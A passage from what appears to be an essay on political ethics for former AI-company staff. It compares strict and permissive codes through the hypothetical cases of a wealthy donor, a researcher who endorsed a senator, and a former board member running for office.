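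| Aguirre, the candidate | He should wait another 14 months | He may run if he explains his vote and any contract that limits him | Whether voters can judge him without a waiting period |

Lund's case shows that both codes leave out the political power that comes with wealth. If he obeyed the strict code and sold all his shares, federal and Californian taxes could take more than a third of the money, but he would still have about $300 million and could give the super PAC $10 million. The sale would remove his conflict of interest but not reduce his power over the election. His gift is 2% of the value of his shares, equivalent to $4,000 for a household with $200,000. People who object on grounds of political equality would object before and after the sale, and equally to a donor on the other side. To satisfy them, a code would need to limit the amount, perhaps to the federal limit on gifts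 to a candidate's own campaign, and cover rich people who never worked in AI.

The argument for a duty to speak hardly applies to Lund's gift, because paying for advertisements doesn't reveal anything he knows. But if he knows that Larkfield hid a serious failure while he ran it, Davis's theory suggests that he should say so, though neither code would require him to.

The codes agree about nearly everything Pryce does, which is encouraging because most former developers who speak in public are closer to her than to Lund. They differ over the sentence in which she endorsed a senator. Advocates of restraint would say it made every former tester look a little more partisan. Defenders of her freedom would say that telling viewers openly what she wanted was more honest than hinting at it. Both sides have a point, but one endorsement by a little-known researcher probably does too little harm to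 justify criticising her in public. She would still be wise to avoid another, because she may want to testify to a committee that the senator's opponents control.

The strict code is hardest to defend in Aguirre's case. Elections have fixed dates, and a seat open this year may not open again for a decade, so a two-year wait could amount to a ban. Running for office also lets voters decide, which is what people who worry about expert partisanship usually ask for. The argument for waiting is stronger for endorsers, who use their credibility without facing a vote. A candidate can hardly claim to be a neutral expert, but restraint would still have some purpose if Aguirre campaigned as one.

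Voters need him to explain the release. His duty to speak is the strongest because he voted on it. Yet board papers are normally confidential, and he may have signed a mutual non-disparagement clause when he left. The permissive code would require him to say so, which would at least tell voters why he won't answer. He could also publicly ask Larkfield to free him from the clause and publish the minutes of the meeting where he voted. If it agreed, voters could read how he had argued instead of taking his word for it.
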